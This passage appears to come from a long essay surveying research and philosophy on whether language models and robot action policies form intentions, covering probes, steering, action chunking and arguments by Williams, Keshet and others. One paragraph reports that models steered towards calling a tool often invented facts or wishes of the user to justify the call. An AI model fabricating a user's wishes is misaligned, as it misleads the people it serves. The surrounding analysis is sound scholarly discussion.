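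Although the figure is only 20.8 per cent, the content of the transplanted state probably made a difference, as the third condition for a sustaining state requires. About five-sixths of the changed moves matched the other decision. If the transplant had merely disturbed the model and sent it to one of the other three moves at random, only about a third would have matched.

The failure of steering is weaker evidence that nothing there guides the move. The probe measured how decided the model was, whereas the steering was meant to change what it had decided. The rest of the reasoning, often more than a thousand tokens, also stayed in the cache and still favoured the original move. The best place to read information may also not be the best place to change it. Kwon (2026) found this in *They Infer What You Meant*, which studied the user's intentions rather than the model's own. A small Qwen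 model represented whether someone sharing their work wanted acknowledgement or criticism, but respected a wish for acknowledgement only 65 per cent of the time. Steering raised this to 98 per cent, but only after Kwon changed how the direction was found and steered at a later layer than the one where the probe worked best.

On this evidence, whatever functions as a proximal intention in the grid agent seems to depend on the reasoning as a whole, including its cached states, rather than on a compact state just before the move.

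### Choices that precede the reasoning

Other researchers have looked for the choice before the model writes any reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues trained probes to predict from a model's internal state at that point whether it would call a tool. They tested two reasoning models on two sets of requests. In all four combinations, when given one case that ended in a call and one that did not, the probes rated the first as more likely to end in a call more than 90 per cent of the time.

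The researchers then steered the models towards or away from calling a tool. At the strongest setting, this reversed the choice in 11 to 79 per cent of cases, while steering in an unrelated direction reversed none. In one case, a user asked a model to play "Baby Shark" when its only tool set the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music, but when steered towards calling a tool, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two AI judges agreed on what had happened in 58 cases like this, where steering had made one model call a tool. In 53 of them, the model had invented facts or wishes of the user.

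Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did something similar with yes-or-no questions and five ordinary chat models. Their probes predicted the final answer well for questions about sport, anachronisms and social behaviour, but less well for logic puzzles, where written reasoning generally helped the models most. We would expect this if the models had an answer ready for easy questions and worked out the hard ones as they wrote. Replacing the reasoning with dots seldom changed an answer. But on questions about anachronisms, replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half the answers in every model, so an early answer could still be overturned.

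In both studies, the researchers kept steering the model while it wrote, so neither study isolates the effect of the model's state before it began reasoning. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that their steering may have acted partly on the words of the final answer. They also had little success steering a reasoning model.

A probe used partway through the reasoning can also mislead by detecting the word that is about to appear. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested a Qwen model just before it mentioned a wrong candidate that it would later reject. Their probe identified the candidate it was about to mention 97 per cent of the time, but the final answer only 22 per cent of the time, close to chance. However, with a different model, task and probe, the final answer was easier to read than the upcoming candidate. This problem doesn't explain the results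 from before the reasoning, since the next word there is not the answer.

Like Libet's experiments, these find a signal that predicts a choice before the choice becomes explicit. Mele's reply to Libet applies here too, because the early signal could be a leaning rather than a settled decision. The fact that misleading reasoning changed so many answers supports this interpretation.

The comparison fails because a model's written reasoning, unlike the times Libet's students gave, is not a report of when it became aware of anything. If a signal comes before the reasoning, it does not follow that the signal came before awareness.

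Libet's students had no reason to move at one moment rather than another, but a request for music gives a model a reason not to call a volume control. A probe might therefore detect a fact about the request, that no suitable tool is available, rather than the model's choice. The two usually occur together because models often choose correctly. The students' reports also came after the movement and did nothing to produce it, while a model's reasoning becomes part of the input from which it produces the call.

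### Robots that move in chunks

A robot's output is bodily movement, so the comparison with people is more direct here. Many recent robots run on *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. These models are slow, and most use *action chunking*, in which the model issues a run of commands at once. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) reports experiments with a two-armed robot run by a model called π0.5, which produces 50 commands at a time, one for every 20 milliseconds. Each chunk covers one second of movement, but a robot often carries out only the first half before it starts on a new chunk.

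Without further measures, nothing the camera picks up during a chunk affects the commands still to come. Sendai, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Leave No Observation Behind*, give a simple formula for how out of date a command can be:

greatest age of the image = steps needed to compute a chunk + steps carried out from it

If computing a plan takes 6 steps and the robot carries out 25 steps of it, the last commands may be based on an image that is 31 steps, or about 620 milliseconds, old. When a target jumps, a person's hand begins to follow it within a third of that time.

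An uncorrected chunk is like the girl's flick, except that the robot has time to correct the movement but doesn't use its camera input to do so. The stored commands are present throughout the movement and determine its course, so they meet the first three conditions for a sustaining state. They fail the fourth because, if the cup moves, the arm still goes to the cup's old position.

Developers accept this because frequent replanning also causes problems. *REACT* (2026) describes a conflict between coherence and reactivity, because longer chunks make movement more consistent but leave the robot acting on outdated information. Suppose one chunk takes the arm over an obstacle and the next, computed from a newer image, takes it underneath. Either route works, but a robot that switches halfway will jerk or hit something.

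### Revising a chunk during the movement

Black, Galliker and Levine propose *real-time chunking*, a method that computes the next chunk of commands while the robot is still carrying out the current one, and makes the two fit together. If a chunk has 16 commands and takes 4 steps to compute, the robot will carry out 4 more of the old commands before the new chunk is ready, so the method freezes those. It keeps the next 7 close to the old plan, giving that plan less weight the further ahead they lie, and computes the last 5 afresh. New images can therefore change the later part of a movement while keeping it connected to the earlier part.

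The researchers tried this on six tasks, including striking a match to light a candle. Adding up to 200 milliseconds of delay did not slow the robot down, while a robot that paused between chunks became steadily slower as the delay grew. A later paper from the same company, Black, Ren and colleagues' *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025), removes the method's extra computation by training the model to continue from commands already fixed.

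The frozen commands are a robot's version of the point of no return. They lasted about 120 milliseconds in the candle-lighting robot, compared with roughly 200 for a person cancelling a movement. In both cases, a change of course takes time to prepare. A 2026 review, *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation*, puts the reaction time with this method at the time needed to compute one chunk, typically 50 to 70 milliseconds for an earlier model. This is the best case, because if an object moves just after the robot has taken its image, the robot can't take the change into account until the next round, and the reaction takes about twice as long.

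Sendai and colleagues leave the chunk alone and add a small, fast network that adjusts each command just before the robot carries it out:

command carried out = planned command + correction

The network calculates the correction at every step from the latest image, the planned command and its place in the chunk. These corrections raised the success rate from 64 to 84 per cent on a set of simulated tasks in which the robot carried out 40 commands from each chunk with a delay of 10 steps. The method closely resembles the fast process that redirects a person's hand while a slower one selects what to touch. A test like Pisella's, in which the robot is told to stop if the object moves, would show whether the instruction can restrain these corrections or whether they follow the object regardless.

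Replanning more often does not always help. In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested versions of π0.5 on moving objects, with only 15 to 20 trials per setting on real robots. One version barely moved at the start of each chunk of planned actions. When it replanned too soon, the scene had hardly changed, so it kept repeating the same slow start. It did better when it carried out more of each chunk before replanning.

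### Moving the world while the robot moves

Pakdamansavoji (2026), in *CALVIN-MAX*, comes close to a target-jump experiment for robots. Ten models carried out instructions in a simulator, and each case had three matched runs. In one nothing changed, in another the change was there when the instruction began, and in the third it came while the robot was moving, usually as the gripper neared the object. This separates two effects:

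total effect = effect of the changed world + effect of the change's timing

All ten models succeeded 4.4 to 9.9 percentage points less often when a change came during the movement than when nothing changed. Changes to what the robot saw, such as a shifted camera, lowered success by 5.4 points less when they came during the movement than when they were there from the start. Returning the arm and the model's memory to the start of the instruction removed this difference, so it seems to have come from progress the robot had already made.

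Timing made no detectable difference to success when the change was to the scene or the robot, such as moving the target or pushing the arm. If leftover commands kept driving the arm towards the old position, we might expect a late change to do more harm than an early one. But the robot had also made progress by then, which could have offset the harm. Success is also a coarse measure, because a robot that first reaches for the wrong place may still have time to recover. Pisella and colleagues, by contrast, could examine the path of the hand within a fraction of a second.

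CALVIN-MAX also contains 298 cases in which the instruction itself changes, though Pakdamansavoji's main results do not include them. These cases come closer to changing a person's intention halfway through a reach. But a robot might turn to the new goal only because its model receives the current instruction each time it computes a chunk. To find out whether the robot holds the goal internally, researchers would have to delete the instruction halfway through the movement and see whether the next chunk still moved the robot toward the goal.

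## Philosophical arguments about intention in language models

Suppose researchers ran that experiment, and the robot kept reaching for the cup after they deleted its instruction. Some internal state would then be sustaining the reach, but a philosopher could still deny that this state was an intention. People who intend to do something have usually settled on doing it, and they don't drop it for no reason. Whether a language model has anything like this commitment depends partly on what we require of an intention.

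### Williams's five marks

In the preprint "Intention-like representations in language models?", Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, considers two kinds of internal state. Function vectors set a task, such as giving opposites. Output features make a particular output more likely, as the "rabbit" feature did in Claude 3.5 Haiku's couplet. Williams compares both with five characteristics that philosophers have associated with intentions. He explains these characteristics in a long interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, *#26 Iwan Williams*.

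| Mark | Example in a person | Williams's finding for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | An intention to put beer in the fridge has the job of changing the fridge, whereas a belief about the beer has the job of matching it | Some evidence, with two doubts |
| Distality | People can intend to click their fingers now or to retire in their sixties | Fairly strong evidence, over short distances |
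| Abstraction | A dancer may intend exact movements, while a job-seeker intends only to find something well paid | Fairly strong evidence |
| Commitment | An intention to eat the cake settles a conflict between wanting cake and wanting to lose weight, and tends to last | The weakest match |
| Planning | Someone who intends to go on holiday next summer has to buy tickets and rule out conflicting plans | Fairly strong evidence for output features |

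According to the abstract on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page, some states in language models resemble intentions in many respects but differ from human intentions in important ways. Williams doubts there is a clear yes-or-no answer to whether these models have intentions, and thinks current models may be a borderline case.

Most of his marks come from Bratman's work on how people plan ahead, so they apply mainly to prior intentions. Directive function is the only mark that concerns a state's effect on behaviour, and it doesn't require that effect to continue. A state could have all five marks and stop affecting behaviour after the first word of a line. Conversely, the man who smashes a vase in a rage has an intention in action, though he never planned to smash it.

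### Whether the states direct anything

One of Williams's doubts about directive function concerns the word "function". In a thin sense, a thing's function is the part it plays in producing what a larger system does. In a richer sense, its function is the useful effect that explains why it is there, as pumping blood explains why we have hearts. The "rabbit" feature clearly has a function in the thin sense. It has a directive function in the richer sense only if training favoured it because it directs the model's writing. But a model that is learning to predict the next token writes nothing, so any directing the feature does might be a side effect. Pre-caching doesn't remove this doubt, because during training it helps the model predict later words that somebody else has already written. Models that developers also train on their own output are better candidates for directive function in the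 richer sense.

Williams's other doubt is about states that form while a model is still reading its prompt. The model writes nothing until it has read the whole prompt, so until then such a state affects only other internal states, and it may describe the text more than it directs anything. Suppose a user pastes in a finished couplet, and a "rabbit" state forms at the end of the first line. That state is a prediction of how the second line ends, and it is wrong if the line ends on "habit". If the model has to write the second line itself, the same state might be a plan.

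The rhyme experiments partly answer this. When Maar and colleagues steered a state at the end of the first line, they changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it, so a state that forms before the model starts the second line can direct how it writes that line. In *Where's the Plan?*, by contrast, Qwen and Llama models made almost no use of the rhyme information at the line break. The answer therefore depends on the model and the position. Timing alone shouldn't disqualify a state, since a person's prior intention doesn't move her muscles when she forms it either, but the state does have to affect what the model does later.

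### Leaning towards a word without settling on it

Williams's argument about commitment starts from the features active in Haiku at the end of the carrot line. These include one for "rabbit" and others for different endings, such as "habit" and "grab it". They are active at the same time, and all seem to influence both the final word and the words leading up to it. Even at the last step, the model produces only probabilities, from which a program samples. In ten runs, the final word might be "rabbit" seven times and something else three times.

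An intention commits a person to one option. A man can want to spend the same week in Denmark and in Thailand, but something has gone wrong if he *intends* to do both. Once he intends to go to Denmark, he has ruled out Thailand. Williams concludes that the output features bias the model towards an outcome without committing it to one. He allows that researchers may yet find another state that does commit it. But he suspects that the problem is more fundamental, because these networks always have many features active at once, and a bias is good enough for the tasks they have to solve.

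One could reply that people's motor systems also prepare several movements before making one. For example, the activity that Fried recorded before a key press might have been two processes, one for each hand, racing towards a threshold. So competition before an action doesn't count against there being an intention. However, a person's competing processes are settled by the time she presses the key, whereas "rabbit" and "habit" can both keep influencing the second line while the model writes it.

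A person can have settled on pressing a key without having settled on which hand to use. In Brozzo's terms, her intention to press the key lies above any intention to press it with her left hand. Williams's three candidate words all rhyme with "grab it", so all of them are compatible with a plan to rhyme. His argument therefore shows at most that the model has not settled on a word. To show that it has not settled on the rhyme, we would need to find endings with different sounds competing in the same way. Maar and colleagues found it easier to change a model's rhyme than its choice between two words with the same rhyme, which suggests that the rhyme is a better place than the word to look for a commitment.

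Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, offer a different reply. People often keep a Plan B in mind that affects how they carry out Plan A. For example, someone who means to take the train may walk to the station past the bus stop. Friedman and Duede ask whether a model that settles on one rhyme, but writes a line that would also suit another, is so different from such a person.

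A critic could reasonably object that the model's case differs from the woman's in an important way. She takes the bus only if the train is cancelled, whereas the model in Williams's example ends on "habit" in some runs even though "rabbit" is still available. To count as a fallback, "habit" would have to be an ending the model used when its preferred one became unavailable.

### What sampling adds to the argument

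The sampled token doesn't by itself supply the missing commitment, because being unable to undo something isn't the same as having settled on it. Once the program has picked "starving", the model can't take it back, and "starving" suits "rabbit" better than "habit". Similarly, a chess player who touches the wrong piece may have to move it even though she never decided to.

The reply works better when the sampled words state a plan. If a model writes in its notes that it will end on "rabbit", those words can make it much more likely to do so. They would then play part of the role of a prior intention, as long as the model didn't drop the plan for no reason. The grid agent that Okcu and colleagues studied gives some idea of how stable such choices are. Adding one sentence in favour of another move often changed its answer, even late in its reasoning. This need not mean its commitment was weak,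 because a person who read in her own notes that she had found a mistake would also reconsider. Adding a neutral sentence seldom changed the answer, which is closer to the stability we expect of an intention.

Developers can also remove the chance element. A setting called temperature, *T*, makes the draw more or less random by changing each token's probability *p*:

new p = p^(1/T) ÷ (sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens)

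Suppose a model at the last step gives "rabbit" a probability of 0.7, "habit" 0.2 and a third word 0.1. (The last two figures are invented.) When *T* is 1, these probabilities don't change. When *T* is 0.5, the probability of "rabbit" rises to 0.49 ÷ 0.54, or about 0.91. With *greedy decoding*, the program always takes the most likely token, so the model would write "rabbit" every time.

Greedy decoding answers only half of Williams's argument, because the "habit" feature would still be active and still influence the line. It would also be strange if changing a setting could give a model commitments while leaving the states behind that word unchanged. But for the same reason, random sampling can't take a commitment away. In the accumulator model, when a person reaches for her coffee depends on chance, but she still intends to drink it. The continuing influence of the rival endings is better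 evidence for Williams's argument.

That evidence counts against prior intentions, and against proximal intentions in Mele's sense, which require a person to have settled on what she is doing. But it has little bearing on whether a state sustains the line. For example, two men can keep a stalled car moving even if each hopes to leave it at a different garage.

*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) uses Bratman's account of why people need intentions to raise a related doubt. People have limited time to think, so they commit themselves and stop looking for something better, even at the risk of missing it. The paper argues that chatbots instead use methods based on reinforcement learning to make approximately optimal choices, and that it is unclear whether this involves commitment to any particular outcome. This doubt too concerns prior intentions. The argument seems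 to confuse how a model was trained with how it works afterwards. Training that rewards good results might well produce a model that makes commitments, since they save effort, which is useful when a model has a limited number of tokens for its reasoning.

### Keshet on selection and ownership

Keshet (2026) reaches a more negative conclusion in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, a paper about moral responsibility. Keshet thinks responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to an action. Such an agent needs *intrinsic intentionality*, meaning that its states are about things for the agent itself and not just for an interpreter. It must also be able to take its actions as its own. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but has not made a mistake. Keshet argues that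 transformers are like the thermometer in this respect.

On this view, sampling selects a token without anyone choosing it. The same applies to reasoning models. A model may write several explanations and pick the one that comes up most often, but that does not mean it has weighed them as reasons or endorsed one.

Keshet's argument depends little on sampling, despite the paper's title. Keshet counts greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, among the ways of choosing a token, and accepts that free will doesn't require indeterminism. The conclusion would be the same if every model used greedy decoding. The argument rests almost entirely on the claim about intrinsic intentionality. If that claim is right, models have neither prior intentions nor intentions in action, because none of their states has the right kind of content. But then no experiment with steering or patching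 could count for or against the claim. Keshet replies to functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, that a causal role alone doesn't make a state meaningful for the system that has it, but a functionalist would ask what else is needed.

Two of Keshet's supporting claims are open to factual objections. Keshet claims that models do not sample during training. This is true when they learn to predict text, but not during reinforcement learning. Keshet also claims that nothing suggests models attribute actions to themselves. However, Claude models sometimes disown words that an experimenter has put into their answers, and Lindsey showed that this depends on their earlier internal states. Their judgement is unreliable and falls far short of taking responsibility for one's actions, but it is some evidence that they distinguish their own words from others'.

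### Agents that maintain themselves

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, start from living things. A bacterium swimming towards sugar is their model of an agent, and it meets three conditions:

- **Individuality:** it produces and maintains itself, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings.
- **Normativity:** because it can die, some things are good or bad for it, so its goals come from its own make-up.
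- **Interactional asymmetry:** it is the source of what it does, since it regulates its own exchange with its surroundings.

A patient being washed by a nurse meets the first two conditions but not the third, because he isn't the source of the washing, so it isn't his action. Barandiaran and Almendros argue that ChatGPT fails the first two conditions outright, because engineers built it and keep it running, and its goals come from a training process outside it. They say it partly fails the third because it only reacts to prompts.

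They also say that purposeful action is "imbued with purpose all along its unfolding", which is close to what Frankfurt demanded, and deny that a transformer's output is like this. So their position bears on sustaining states as well as prior intentions. They hold it partly because they think the model has no internal state or memory beyond the text that returns to it as input. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and leaves himself notes. This is right about what remains in the model's parameters after a conversation, but wrong about what happens during one, since the cache holds internal states from earlier positions that help cause later words.

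They concede that feeding a model its own output lets it change course, and that agent software increases this effect. But they say that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it. This seems too strong for reasoning models, which sometimes propose a wrong answer and reject it a few lines later.

The other two conditions don't obviously have much to do with intention. A soldier who digs a trench on orders has taken his goal from somebody else but still digs intentionally. A patient who depends on a ventilator to stay alive can still intend to raise her arm. Barandiaran and Almendros could answer that both are living beings who act from purposes of their own. That may be what it takes to be an autonomous agent, which their conditions are meant to define, but it is less clear that a state can sustain an act only in such a being.

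### Dispositions to act

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) suggested that models might manage fleeting coordination in one session but probably lacked the sustained, nested intentions people have. For example, a philosophy lecturer intends to teach her students something, and as part of that she intends to explain an objection to utilitarianism. Coding agents have since made it harder to maintain that models lack such intentions.

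In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) describe agents that break a large programming task into parts, write a plan as a list, follow it, run tests and try something else when the tests fail. Goldstein and Levinstein think that beliefs, desires and intentions require both internal representations and dispositions to act. They argue at length that models have the representations, but leave open whether models have the dispositions.

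Goldstein and Levinstein consider *interpretationism*, the view that a system has intentions if its behaviour is complex enough and intentions best explain it. Coding agents seem to qualify, but users set their goals, each session usually starts from nothing, and their several layers of training and instructions may not add up to one set of aims. Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as the most serious threat. If a slight rewording of a request makes a model behave quite differently, it is hard to see its actions as different means to one goal. In response, they suggest that each session might involve a separate agent with its own aims, or that a single hidden aim, such as pleasing the user, might explain the variety.

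Instability seems more damaging to lasting desires than to intentions in action, which need to last only as long as the act. An agent that would have written a different program yesterday may still be carrying out today's plan. Its behaviour is good evidence for something like a prior intention, since the written plan settles what it will do later. The agent also corrects departures from the plan when it rewrites code that has failed a test, and a state that sustains the action should help it do this. But we can't tell from the behaviour whether an internal state kept the work on course or the model reread its plan at every step.

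On the other view, *representationalism*, whether a model has an intention depends on whether one of its internal states plays the right causal role. Goldstein and Levinstein expect this question to be easier to settle, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model. Representationalism is also the view that fits the search for a sustaining state, since such a state has a particular causal role.

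Williams also co-wrote a more favourable paper, "Artificial Artists and their Intentions". According to its abstract on PhilPeople, the paper distinguishes three kinds of intention that might be necessary for being the author of an artwork, and cites evidence that all three may arise in at least some AI models. Many philosophers deny that a model can be such an author, because they think authorship requires intentions and models have none. The paper is compatible with Williams's mixed verdict if making art takes less commitment than planning a holiday. A poet can be the author of a couplet without having settled on its last word when she begins. The argument could support either proximal intentions or intentions in action, since some artists follow a sketch and others find out what they are making as they go.

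### Checking states against a list

Friedman and Duede object mainly to the method that Williams and others use, in which a researcher lists the functions of an intention, finds an internal state that has them, and concludes that the state is an intention or something like one. Friedman and Duede argue that this method can't rule out other attitudes with similar functions.

Their clearest example is Bratman's distinction between believing something and merely *accepting* it, which means treating it as true for some practical purpose. A builder might accept that a job will cost £10,000 when deciding whether to take it on, although he believes it will cost less. Both attitudes guide what he does, and both have to be fairly consistent. To tell them apart, we have to change the stakes or the evidence and see how he responds. A probe that detects whether a model represents a sentence as true can't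 distinguish belief from acceptance by itself.

Friedman and Duede want researchers to vary a model's prompts, tools, training and conversation history, and to examine its internals using hypotheses drawn from its behavior. They compare this to neuroscience research on fish that navigate using weak electric fields, which the fish alter when they meet to avoid jamming each other. Scientists had studied this response by applying signals to the whole fish. They tried the more localized signals that prey produce only after watching the fish catch prey, and this led them to a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

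This criticism is fair to probes but less fair to the rhyme experiments, in which researchers changed a state and then looked at what the model wrote, though only in a narrow range of situations. Arghal and colleagues came closer to what Friedman and Duede ask for. When they removed the locked door, their agent still fetched the key, a habit that someone looking only at its internal map might have mistaken for part of a plan. But behaviour isn't enough either, since a reader couldn't tell from the couplets by Haiku and Gemma which model had planned its ending.

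The objection applies to both prior intentions and sustaining states, and it suggests a test of Williams's missing mark. Researchers could let a model begin a line that it plans to end on "rabbit", then interrupt it with either a pointless remark or a good reason to avoid animals. If the "rabbit" state kept guiding the line after the remark but not after the reason, it would have some of the stability of a commitment. If both interruptions dislodged the state, or neither did, it would be less like an intention, however many other marks of intention it had.
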